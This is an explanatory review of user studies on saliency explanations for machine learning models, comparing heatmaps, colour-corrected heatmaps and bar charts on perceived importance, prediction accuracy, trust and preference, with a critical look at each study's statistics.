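Sixty people who had not taken part in the first experiment rated words from 150 new review sentences. Each person saw 50 sentences as plain heatmaps, 50 as corrected heatmaps and 50 as bar charts. This produced 9,000 ratings, 3,000 for each format. Everyone saw the sentences in the same order, but the order of the formats varied, so different people saw the same sentence in different formats.

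The correction relied on a statistical model of how 50 earlier participants had read random scores. The experiment tested it with new readers, new sentences and real scores all at once. The correction would have to work under these conditions to be useful in practice, but a failure wouldn't show which of the three changes caused it.

Schuff and colleagues again analysed the ratings with an ordinal GAMM, this time fitting a separate curve for each property in each format, so word length, for example, has three curves. Although every participant used all three formats, the model gives each person only one starting point and one slope for saliency across them. It therefore can't show whether the correction helped some people and misled others.

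### Bars lowered the ratings and correction raised them

The format affected the overall level of the ratings (p < 0.0001). Compared with plain heatmaps, bar charts lowered perceived importance by 0.60 on the latent scale (standard error 0.16), and corrected heatmaps raised it by 1.11 (standard error 0.25). These give plausible ranges of roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for the fall and 0.6 to 1.6 for the rise.

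The thresholds in this experiment were −1, 0.95, 2.37, 3.67, 5.06 and 6.83, which makes the middle categories about 1.3 to 1.4 wide. Bars therefore lowered ratings by a little less than half a category, and correction raised them by about four fifths of one. For example, take a word with a predicted importance of 3.0 in a plain heatmap, near the middle of the range for a rating of 4. The formula given earlier for the ordinal GAMM turns the three predictions into these probabilities:

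| Rating | Bar chart (2.40) | Plain heatmap (3.00) | Corrected heatmap (4.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 30% | 23% | 11% |
| 4 | 29% | 31% | 24% |
| 5 | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| 6 | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| 7 | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The most likely rating is 3 with bars (average about 3.6), 4 with a plain heatmap (about 4.0) and 5 with a corrected heatmap (about 4.8).

These shifts affect every word equally, so they don't change how words compare within one format and are not biases in themselves. They would matter if people compared explanations across formats. Ratings from a developer who used bar charts and a colleague who used corrected heatmaps would differ by about 1.7 on the latent scale, which is more than one rating category.

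The rise in average ratings with corrected heatmaps suggests that the correction made the heatmaps redder overall, which is a risk with the unusual reference word that Schuff and colleagues used. If the correction had made about as many words paler as redder, average ratings should have stayed roughly the same. Schuff and colleagues also found that the corrected heatmaps raised ratings mainly at the low end of the saliency scale.

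### The results for every property

The table shows the p-value for each property in each format, with the effective degrees of freedom (edf) in brackets. As before, ticks mark p-values below 0.05, and an edf near zero means a flat curve.

| Property | Plain heatmap | Corrected heatmap | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | ✓ <0.0001 (11.4) | ✓ <0.0001 (5.5) | ✓ <0.0001 (11.1) |
| Word length | ✓ <0.0001 (1.8) | ✓ 0.021 (2.4) | 0.38 (0.0009) |
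| Display index | 0.26 (1.5) | 0.64 (0.0009) | ✓ 0.025 (1.7) |
| Sentence length | 0.23 (0.0005) | ✓ <0.0001 (2.4) | 0.90 (0.0004) |
| Saliency rank | ✓ 0.0002 (0.9) | ✓ <0.0001 (4.2) | ✓ <0.0001 (1.0) |
| Word frequency | ✓ <0.0001 (1.8) | ✓ <0.0001 (2.9) | ✓ <0.0001 (1.7) |
| Sentiment | 0.063 (1.1) | ✓ 0.0020 (1.7) | 0.051 (1.0) |
| Word position | 0.98 (0.0004) | 0.96 (0.0005) | ✓ 0.017 (1.3) |
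| Capitalisation | 0.43 (0.0009) | ✓ 0.025 (1.1) | 0.45 (0.0003) |
| Grammatical role | 0.34 (0.006) | 0.20 (1.5) | 0.58 (0.001) |
| Order of formats | ✓ 0.0044 (3.8) | ✓ <0.0001 (4.5) | 0.56 (0.0007) |

The last row shows whether ratings in a format depended on the order in which people saw the three formats. This order is not a property of a word or sentence.

### What bars changed

The clearest success was using bar charts to reduce the effect of word length on the ratings. This effect was strong with plain heatmaps, but with bar charts the curve of ratings against word length was almost perfectly flat. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation, because the same people provided the same number of ratings in both formats. The result also fits the idea that word length affects ratings of heatmaps because longer words have a larger coloured area behind them.

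Schuff and colleagues found that ratings rose with saliency in much the same way for bars and plain heatmaps, so this improvement did not come with a weaker response to the scores. They call the similarity remarkable for two such different displays.

Bar charts did not remove the effect of saliency rank, although Schuff and colleagues had expected them to. People who think of importance as relative may have used the bars to rank the words.

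Word frequency affected the ratings in all three formats, including bar charts, so the effect probably doesn't come from how people perceive colour. Readers may instead have opinions about how much common words matter. The results for sentiment were also nearly the same for plain heatmaps (p = 0.063) and bars (p = 0.051), which is consistent with an effect of beliefs about which words should matter.

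Bars seem to have done worse than plain heatmaps in two respects, since word position and display index had significant effects with bars but not with plain heatmaps. Both p-values are only moderately small, though, and the table contains 27 tests of properties other than saliency and the order of formats. One or two of these tests would fall below 0.05 by chance if none of the properties had an effect.

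The order in which people saw the formats affected the results for both kinds of heatmap but had no detectable effect for bar charts. People may have judged a shade of pink partly by the colours they had seen in an earlier format, whereas they could compare a bar with the top and bottom of its own chart. If so, this would support the argument for fixed end points, although people still compared words within a sentence when using bar charts.

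### Why one tick and one missing tick don't prove a difference

An effect that is significant in one format and non-significant in another may be almost the same size in both. A tick that appears or disappears within a row of the table therefore doesn't show that a remedy created or removed an effect.

For example, imagine that an effect has an estimated strength of 0.50 in one format and 0.30 in another, each with a standard error of 0.20. The first estimate is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.13). The difference between them is 0.20. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is

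√(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.28

The difference is smaller than its standard error (p = 0.48), so the data give no good reason to think the formats differ.

In the sentiment row, for example, the effect is significant for corrected heatmaps and narrowly misses significance for the other two formats. This is weak evidence that correction strengthened the influence of sentiment, because the effect may have been present in all three formats.

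A better method is to subtract one curve from the other and test the difference. Schuff and colleagues plotted this difference between each remedy and the plain heatmap, and marked the significant parts of each curve in red. In one comparison they discuss, the curves for practice seemed to run in opposite directions, with higher ratings at first for bars and lower ones for plain heatmaps. But the difference was not significant at any point, so the tick for bars in the display index row doesn't show that bars introduced a new practice effect.

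That plot runs from −0.5 to 0.5 on the latent scale, while the corresponding plot for word length runs from −1.5 to 0.5. These ranges include the margins of error, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that bars and plain heatmaps differed more in how word length affected ratings than in how practice did. This difference and the flat curve for bars make the word-length result more convincing than the other changes in the table.

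### Did correction remove the effect of practice?

Schuff and colleagues present the result for display index, which tracks practice, as evidence that colour correction worked. The practice curve was flat with corrected heatmaps, and they conclude that the correction removed a bias present in the other two formats.

But the effect of practice was not significant with plain heatmaps either (p = 0.26). The fitted curve showed lower ratings at the start, but it was too uncertain to establish that ratings changed over the session. The flat curve after correction could mean that the correction cancelled a practice effect, or that there was little or no practice effect to cancel. Telling these apart would require a significant difference between the curves for corrected and plain heatmaps, and Schuff and colleagues do not cite one.

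The effect of practice was also hard to measure because the sentences came in a fixed order, which makes it difficult to separate from the effect of the particular sentences that came late. This problem affects all three formats equally, so comparing their curves is safer than interpreting one alone. But the display index counts all the sentences a person has seen, in any format. If each format came in a single block, some people saw their first corrected heatmap at sentence 101, after 100 sentences in other formats.

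Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that the correction did not work for word length, and describe the remaining effect as a "different but equally distorting bias". This is striking because word length was one of the best-established effects in the model behind the correction.

Sentence length and capitalisation also had significant effects with corrected heatmaps but not with plain ones. The contrast is especially large for sentence length, where the curve was flat for plain heatmaps (p = 0.23) but clearly not for corrected ones (p < 0.0001). The correction may have created this effect by adding colour in longer sentences to offset a bias that was absent with integrated gradients scores.

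A similar mistake could explain the effect of capitalisation. In the first experiment, capitalisation had no significant effect (p = 0.16). But the statistical model still included an estimate for it, because the penalty that flattens unsupported curves did not apply to categories such as "first letter capitalised". The correction would have changed the colours of capitalised words using that uncertain estimate.

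### Original scores or displayed colours?

These explanations assume that the analysis used the original saliencies of the words in the corrected heatmaps. It might instead have used the corrected saliencies, which determined the colours that people saw. The choice changes what the curves mean, as an example with an invented rule shows:

perceived importance = 10 × displayed saliency + 0.1 × number of letters

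"Thanks" and "Don" both have an original saliency of 0.5. In a plain heatmap, readers would perceive an importance of 5.6 for "Thanks" and 5.3 for "Don". A perfect correction makes "Thanks" slightly paler and "Don" slightly redder until the two seem equally important:

| Word | Letters | Original saliency | Displayed saliency | Perceived importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 6 | 0.500 | 0.485 | 5.45 |
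| Don | 3 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 5.45 |

In an analysis based on the original saliencies, two words with the same score have the same perceived importance, which correctly shows that word length no longer matters. In an analysis based on the displayed saliencies, "Thanks" has the same perceived importance as the other word despite its paler colour. Each letter therefore still appears to add 0.1, exactly as in the plain heatmap, even though the correction worked perfectly.

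If Schuff and colleagues used the original saliencies, the effects of word length and sentence length in the corrected heatmaps are evidence that the correction failed for these properties, while the flat curve for practice is at least compatible with success. If they used the displayed saliencies, neither the effects nor the flat curve shows whether the correction worked. An effect of word length would be expected even after a perfect correction, and a flat curve for practice would mean only that people rated the same colour the same way throughout the session.

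The paper does not make clear which saliencies the analysis used. It defines saliency as colour intensity, which suggests the displayed values. But it also uses the term "color saturation" when comparing the curves for all three formats, including bar charts, where saliency determined the height of a bar, so the term may just be a loose name for the score.

The results are easier to explain if the saliencies are the original scores rather than the corrected ones. People rated low-saliency words higher in corrected heatmaps than in plain ones, which makes sense if the correction had made those words redder. If the words had the same pale colour in both formats, readers would have been reacting differently to the same pink. The new effect of sentence length is also easier to explain if the correction had changed the colours behind words with the same original score.

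This evidence is only indirect, because words that the correction made pale differ from words that were pale to begin with, and the statistical model may not have captured every difference. Schuff and colleagues released their data and analysis code, which could be used to resolve the question more directly than the published curves. Until it is resolved, the corrected column of the table doesn't show how well the correction worked.

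### How far the results support "better-calibrated understanding"

Schuff and colleagues conclude that both remedies can reduce the effect of specific properties and lead to a better-calibrated understanding of the explanation. They also say that most of the other properties showed no such improvement, so the conclusion is based on one property for each remedy, word length for bar charts and practice for correction.

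With bar charts, people's ratings of a word's importance to the model no longer depended on the word's length, which doesn't indicate importance. Someone using a bar chart to decide whether "Thanks" or "Don" mattered more should therefore be less likely to favour the longer word. But the ratings can't show whether people read the actual scores more accurately.

The table doesn't support the claim for colour correction. Of the nine properties other than saliency, three had a significant effect with plain heatmaps, four with bars and six with corrected heatmaps. These counts are crude because they treat weak and strong effects alike and depend on the 0.05 threshold. But a general improvement in calibration should not have raised the count from three to six, at least if the analysis used the original saliencies.

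On the same assumption, correction may also have made it harder to tell important words from unimportant ones. If low-scoring words seem more important than before while high-scoring words seem about the same, their ratings move closer together. Schuff and colleagues treat the difference in the saliency curves as neither good nor bad, which is reasonable when there is no correct rating. But a developer who wants to see which words the model ignored would have reason to prefer the plain heatmap.

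A fairer overall comparison would measure the size of the biases instead of counting them. The model fitted to this experiment could predict a bias score *b* for each of *N* real words in each format, using the word's original saliency and a reference context shown in the same format. The average size of the bias would then be

*B* = (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … + |*b*ₙ|) / *N*

A remedy that removed a small word-length bias but added a large sentence-length bias would raise *B*, and so would correctly count as making things worse. A reference in the same format would keep the general rise or fall in ratings out of the comparison. But a low *B* would count as a success only if ratings still rose clearly with saliency, as they did for bars.

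### Has anyone repeated the test?

Jacovi and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results on biases in how people read plain heatmaps, using a different kind of English text. They did not test bar charts or colour correction, so their results add evidence of the problem but do not show whether either remedy solves it.

Schuff's doctoral dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (2024), includes the research in a section headed "Heatmaps Considered Harmful". The dissertation covers alternative visualisations and has an appendix on the integrated gradients and correction study, but it is based on the same research, so it is not an independent replication. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* studies how display design affects people's judgements, but for images, which have no counterpart to word length.

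No independent replication of either remedy had come to light by October 2026. The search was limited, however, so one may exist.

A new experiment could avoid several problems of the first one. If each participant saw only one format, ratings of corrected heatmaps could not depend on earlier experience with bars. Showing each person the sentences in a different random order would separate the effect of practice from the effect of particular sentences. Researchers could also add a heatmap made redder overall by the same amount as the corrected one, but without using the properties of the words. If both heatmaps produced the same ratings, the word-by-word predictions would have contributed nothing.

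## What the choice of format does to prediction, trust and preference

The experiments on bar charts and corrected heatmaps asked readers how important a word seemed, not what the model would do next. Later studies have compared displays by measuring how well people predict or understand a model, how much they trust it and which display they prefer.

Designers seem to favour heatmaps. The systematic review *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) found that heatmaps were the most common way to visualise an explanation, although bar charts were also common.

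### Predicting a classifier that makes mistakes

Schuff, Adel and Vu asked 200 people on Mechanical Turk to predict the outputs of a simple sentiment classifier. The classifier adds up a positive or negative score for each word and calls the sentence positive if the total is above zero and negative otherwise. These scores determine each decision, so a heatmap or bar chart of them is faithful by design, and bad predictions can't be caused by an unfaithful explanation.

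A classifier this simple makes systematic mistakes. It doesn't account for negation, so it labels "Not bad!" negative. It also treats "don't" differently from "do not", so it labels "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive. The heatmap of "I don't like it!" coloured only "like", which could have helped an attentive reader notice that the classifier ignores "don't".

Schuff, Adel and Vu divided the participants into eight groups of 25. Three groups saw examples of the classifier's decisions, one with no explanation, one with heatmaps and one with bar charts. Three more groups saw the same material and could also type in their own sentences to see how the classifier would respond. The last two groups saw no explanations and worked with versions of the classifier with random noise added to the word scores.

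Everyone went through the same steps:

1. The participant studied 20 invented restaurant reviews with the classifier's decisions, half of which were wrong.
2. The participant predicted the classifier's decisions for 20 new sentences, such as "I expected it to be better."
3. The participant filled in questionnaires about how predictable the classifier seemed, how much they trusted it and related matters.

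The original classifier also misjudges half of the new sentences. Someone who learned nothing from the examples and gave their own opinion of each review would therefore predict only 10 of the 20 decisions correctly. Doing better required learning how the classifier goes wrong.

The format had no significant effect on how many predictions were correct (p = 0.24). For people who couldn't type in their own sentences, the estimated improvement over no explanation was 4 percentage points with bar charts and 5 with heatmaps. Both estimates have a standard error of about 3 points, so the true effect of each could plausibly be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 10 points. Explanations may therefore still help people predict, and the experiment could have missed a difference of several points between the two formats, but it gives no reason to think that either format is better for prediction.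 Schuff, Adel and Vu point out that a 2025 meta-analysis by Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation in how well people performed with decision support.

Both formats showed how strongly each word counted, but not whether it counted towards a positive or a negative decision. A person who saw a strong colour behind "not" had to work out from the examples which way the word counted. Displays that showed the direction might have helped more.

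### Feeling able to predict the model

Schuff, Adel and Vu developed a six-statement questionnaire to measure how predictable the classifier seemed. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" from 1 to 7, and their score was the average of the six ratings.

People who saw heatmaps gave higher scores than people who saw bar charts (p = 0.010). The estimated difference was 0.30 points, about a third of the standard deviation among all participants (0.89).

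This result applies to people who only looked at the examples. Among those who also tried out their own sentences, estimated scores were instead about 0.1 points higher for bar charts. Schuff, Adel and Vu did not report a test of that difference, so it may be due to chance, but they found that the effect of the format depended on whether people interacted with the classifier (p = 0.04). The results therefore don't show that heatmaps make a system feel more predictable in general.

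The groups in this part of the analysis were also not fully random. About 21% of the people who could have typed in sentences never did, and the analysis grouped them with people who had no such option. Curious or careful people may have been more likely to try out the classifier.

The statistical model also adjusted for participants' other answers, including their trust and their scores on a similar questionnaire about how transparent, understandable and predictable a system is. Scores on the two questionnaires were closely related (r = 0.86). The 0.30 points are therefore the difference between the groups among people who gave similar answers to the other questions. If the format also changed those answers, the overall difference could be larger or smaller. A designer would learn more from a plain comparison of the group averages.

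How predictable people found the classifier was a poor guide to how many correct predictions they made, with a simple correlation close to zero (r = 0.05). After adjusting for other factors, people who found the classifier more predictable made somewhat more correct predictions (p = 0.01). But in the reverse analysis, the number of correct predictions did not significantly help explain how predictable people found the classifier (p = 0.14).

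Random noise lowered the share of correct predictions by roughly 15 percentage points, according to the published estimates, but had no detectable effect on how predictable people found the classifier (p = 0.67). Schuff, Adel and Vu suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand something better than they do. Participants had their own opinions about whether a restaurant review was positive, and may have mistaken these for knowledge of the classifier. In an earlier experiment with coloured shapes and meaningless categories, where people had no such opinions to rely on, their ratings of predictability did fall when the system was less predictable.

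### Which format gives the wrong impression?

If heatmaps make people more confident than bar charts do, but no better at predicting, heatmaps could be making people overconfident. It could also be that heatmap readers judge their ability correctly and bar charts make people doubt theirs too much.

To tell whether heatmap readers are overconfident or bar chart readers are underconfident, we need to compare confidence with performance on the same scale. Suppose heatmap readers expect to get 85% of their predictions right, and bar chart readers expect 75%. If both groups get 75% right, the heatmap readers are overconfident. If both get 85% right, the bar chart readers are underconfident. The questionnaire can't distinguish these cases because a score of 5.4 out of 7 for predictability doesn't correspond to any percentage. Researchers could instead ask people how sure they are of each prediction,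 from 50% to 100%, and then check how often they are right.

Comparing the formats with the group that saw no explanations doesn't settle it either. In the table of estimates, heatmaps are 0.22 points above no explanation (p = 0.06) and bar charts are 0.08 below it (p = 0.44). Neither difference is significant, but the text of the paper reports a significant difference between bar charts and no explanation (p = 0.047). Even a clear answer would not show which group judged its own ability accurately.

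Schuff, Adel and Vu suggest that within-the-bar bias may lead people to underestimate scores shown as bars. They recommend cumulative bars, in which a second colour fills the space above each bar. This recommendation is a hypothesis, because they did not test cumulative bars in this study and the bias is known from bars that show averages.

### Lower trust with heatmaps

People who saw heatmaps trusted the classifier less than people who saw bar charts (p = 0.005) or no explanations (p = 0.004). This seems to conflict with the finding that heatmaps made the classifier feel more predictable, because people who find a system predictable usually trust it more. In this study, the correlation between perceived predictability and trust was 0.56.

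Part of the puzzle arises because the analysis of trust adjusts for how predictable people found the classifier. Among people who found it equally predictable, those who saw heatmaps trusted it less. But heatmaps also seemed to make the classifier more predictable, which goes with higher trust. The two effects could partly cancel out, so the overall difference in trust between the groups may be small. The effect of heatmaps on trust also depended on whether people had tried out their own sentences.

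Lower trust may have been reasonable, since the classifier got half of the examples wrong. People who trusted the classifier more also made fewer correct predictions (p < 0.01), probably because someone who trusts a sentiment classifier expects it to recognise "Wouldn't recommend." as negative, while someone who has noticed its faults expects it to get this wrong. The experiment found no sign that heatmap readers predicted the classifier's output better than bar chart readers, as they should have if heatmaps made its faults easier to notice.

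### Medical experts rated bars as less helpful

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked medical experts which displays helped them with their work. The study took place on Epistemonikos, a platform that sorts medical research by type so that doctors can find reliable evidence. Five experts from different specialties each classified 200 articles, for example as a systematic review or a randomised trial. A language model suggested a type for each article, with a probability.

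The display showed the "attention" score the model gave each word in the article's summary. Carvallo and colleagues compared plain text with three ways of showing these scores: a coloured background, darker or lighter letters, and a horizontal bar under each word. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words had been, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings, with a dash where the paper shows the result only in a graph.

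| Type of article | Coloured background | Darker letters | Bar under the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

Bars have the lowest rating in every row. Carvallo and colleagues report that the effect of the display depended significantly on the type of article. They call only one difference between displays significant, the advantage of darker letters over bars for randomised trials. They describe coloured backgrounds as more helpful than bars for systematic reviews, but don't say whether that difference was significant. They give no p-values or test statistics for any of these results.

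The 1,000 classified articles make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from only five experts. If one expert strongly disliked the bars, that would affect up to a fifth of the ratings. The analysis that Carvallo and colleagues describe accounts for article type and display, but not for which expert gave each rating. The consistent pattern across article types is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same five experts rated every type.

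The experts also completed a standard questionnaire about workload, on which lower scores mean less of a burden:

| Display | Mental demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 46.1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Coloured background | 37.2 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Darker letters | 49.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bar under the word | 48.5 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

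Coloured backgrounds did best on three of these four measures, and bars did worst on three. But Carvallo and colleagues report no significance tests for workload, and the answers varied widely, with standard deviations of about 16 to 31 points. If each of the five experts answered once per display, a standard deviation of 25 would mean a standard error of about 11 for their average, so an 11-point gap in mental demand could easily be due to chance.

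These bars also differed from the bar charts in the earlier experiments. They were horizontal and sat under the words, so they started at different places on the page, and readers had to compare lengths, which is harder than comparing positions. Carvallo and colleagues describe bar length as the most accurate of their displays and are surprised that the experts did not prefer it. Upright bars on a common baseline would test that idea more fairly, but would be impractical for a long summary.

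None of the displays was popular. Every average in the first table is below 3, the middle of the scale, while the model's probability averaged above 4 with every display. Researchers disagree about whether attention scores reflect a model's reasoning, so the experts may have had good reason to find them unhelpful. The study reports how helpful the experts found each display, but not whether any display led to more correct classifications.

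### When understanding a model lowers trust in it

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied a biased model that used a person's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to decide whether to recommend a loan. In a test, it recommended loans to 24% of men but only 1.4% of women.

In the first part of the study, 438 people, mostly with little knowledge of machine learning, each saw one of six displays for the same seven loan decisions. Kaufman and colleagues kept the scores and order of features the same across displays as far as possible, so that differences in the results would come from the design. Participants answered comprehension questions, such as whether the model would approve the loan and which feature mattered most. They also said whether the model seemed unfair and how much they trusted it. Higher numbers in the table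 mean better comprehension, more perceived bias and more trust.

| Display | What people saw | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars to the left and right, with a table and the model's probabilities | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Bars that add up step by step to the output | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | One long bar divided into sections | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
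| ELI5 | A table with printed scores and coloured rows | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of how the output changes with each feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | If-then rules, mostly in words | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The choice of display significantly affected comprehension (p < 0.001), perceived bias (p = 0.004) and trust (p = 0.03). Comprehension differed greatly between displays that show how much each feature counted and displays that leave people to work it out. The three displays based on bars did slightly better than the coloured table, but they differed from it in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that bars work better than colour.

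The comprehension questions also favoured some displays. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles aren't primarily meant to show feature importance, so the profiles' low score doesn't mean that people learned nothing from them. The questions were also about the applicant on the screen, so they mainly tested whether people could read the display. They didn't test whether people could predict the model's decision about someone new, which Schuff, Adel and Vu did test.

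People who understood the displays better trusted the model slightly less (r = −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues explain this through perceived bias. In their analysis, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The indirect effect of comprehension on trust is therefore

0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

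Once the analysis took perceived bias into account, comprehension had almost no remaining relationship with trust (0.05, p = 0.49).

Correlations like these can't prove what caused what, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three further experiments, each comparing two versions of a display or model. They measured the differences in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
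|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complicated display for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first two rows, trust changed sensibly, as people trusted the biased model less when the display explained it more clearly and trusted a fairer model more. The last row is a warning to designers, because people who saw the more complicated display noticed less bias and trusted the model more, even though it was just as unfair. That display added graphs that appeared when people pointed at a feature, while the simpler one left out the axes. People understood the two versions almost equally well.

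Higher trust therefore counts in favor of a display only if the model is trustworthy. Trust also depended on factors unrelated to the display. People trusted the model much more (by 1.26 standard deviations) when they expected it to give them a loan or thought it would be right to refuse them one.

When Kaufman and colleagues asked participants which parts of the displays helped them understand the model, 186 mentioned colour and 109 mentioned bars. Not every display had bars, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Participants were only moderately good at judging how well they had understood the model, with a correlation of 0.33 between perceived and actual comprehension.

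### Changing the colours of a heatmap

A designer could change a heatmap's colours instead of replacing it with bars. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested three colour scales on heatmaps of photographs. One ran from blue through white to red, Coolwarm used softer blues and reds, and Cividis is designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

Of the 455 participants, 78 reported a visual impairment, which in 55 cases was colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 photographs with heatmaps and judged whether the AI system had identified the object correctly. They also rated their confidence, the effort involved and how efficiently they could work.

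People were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, but their average confidence was 73%. If they meant this as their chance of being right, they were badly overconfident. They also seem to have accepted the system's answer about two thirds of the time, whether it was right or wrong.

Participants with visual impairments were about as accurate as the others, but they reported lower confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. The gap in efficiency was 0.25 with the blue-white-red scale, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm, on a measure where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap. Labarta and colleagues had expected Cividis to narrow the gaps between the groups, but the efficiency gap was wider with Cividis than with the blue-white-red scale.

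Labarta and colleagues conclude that the choice of colours changes people's experience but not their performance. Their published tests don't fully support either half, because they compare people with and without impairments within each colour scale, not one colour scale with another. The wider gap between the two groups with Cividis may be due to chance. Some of the p-values are also too large for the stated number of participants, which suggests that the results for Cividis and Coolwarm come from much smaller groups. When almost everyone is guessing, even a much clearer colour scale is unlikely to show a benefit in performance.

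### Words, decision trees and plots of tabular data

In studies that compare plots with written explanations, people usually say they prefer the writing. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026), about 80% of respondents found written stories about a model's decision coherent, compared with 66% for SHAP plots. For a second kind of question, the figures were 82% and 74%. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), 92% of participants who weren't data scientists found written versions of SHAP explanations easy to interpret. Experts who took part in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, found SHAP plots confusing, and one called them "too difficult for me".

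These results show what people like and find easy, but not whether readers of a story could recover the scores or predict the model's output. People can prefer an explanation that misreports the numbers, as with GPT-3.5's popular but inaccurate descriptions of heatmaps, mentioned earlier.

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), thirty people used explanations in words, maps of feature importance and decision trees, which show a decision as a series of branching choices. They liked the words best and the trees least, and the trees took longer to use. Yet they made significantly fewer consecutive mistakes with the trees than with the other formats. People who preferred the importance maps did not perform best with them, so letting everyone choose their favourite format would not necessarily have improved the results.

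Bars can also mislead people if the software rescales them for every case. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people who criticised SHAP plots said the changing scale had fooled them. The plot drew long bars even when every feature had contributed very little, so they needed extra time to find the real values. This kind of rescaling removes one of the main advantages of a bar chart, its fixed end points.

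Some studies include several formats but cannot show which is better. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used a text heatmap to explain job predictions, bar charts for heart attack risk and an image heatmap for faulty products. The researchers paired each format with a single task to avoid unrealistic combinations and a much longer study for participants. If people understood the bar charts better, the reason could therefore be the medical topic rather than the format.

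### Comparing the studies by what they measured

The table lists the main results by outcome. "Not reported" means that the study gives no result comparing formats on that outcome.

| Study | What people liked or felt | Trust | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff, Adel and Vu | Classifier felt more predictable with heatmaps than bars, if people only looked at examples | Lower with heatmaps than bars, after adjustment | No significant difference in predicting the classifier |
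| Carvallo and colleagues | Bars rated less helpful than coloured backgrounds or darker letters | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Colour mentioned as helpful more often than bars | Highest with one of the least understood displays | Best with displays that stated each feature's importance |
| *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance* | Words preferred to importance maps, and maps to trees | Not reported | Fewest mistakes in a row with trees |

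The medical experts gave bars low ratings for helpfulness, but nobody checked whether they read the bars accurately. Their ratings are therefore compatible with the earlier experiment by Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, in which bar charts removed the effect of word length. A display can prevent a misreading and still be tiresome to use, especially when the reader has to get through 200 articles.

The results on colour scales are also compatible, because the studies set different tasks. Mittelstädt found that people estimated values from colours more accurately when the scale changed in both hue and brightness. Labarta and colleagues saw no benefit from a supposedly clearer scale, but their participants had to decide whether an AI system was right, and perceiving the colours perfectly may not be enough for that.

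Different outcomes don't explain every disagreement. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, health professionals who treat heart disease said the bars and colours of SHAP plots gave them a quick overview, which they liked. The medical experts whom Carvallo and colleagues asked for their opinion disliked bars. The material is a more likely reason for this difference. A SHAP plot lists a patient's measurements next to their bars, so it has no running text to interrupt, while bars under every word of a summary make it harder to read. The health professionals also said that the explanations matched their clinical experience, so part of their praise may have been for the scores rather than the display.
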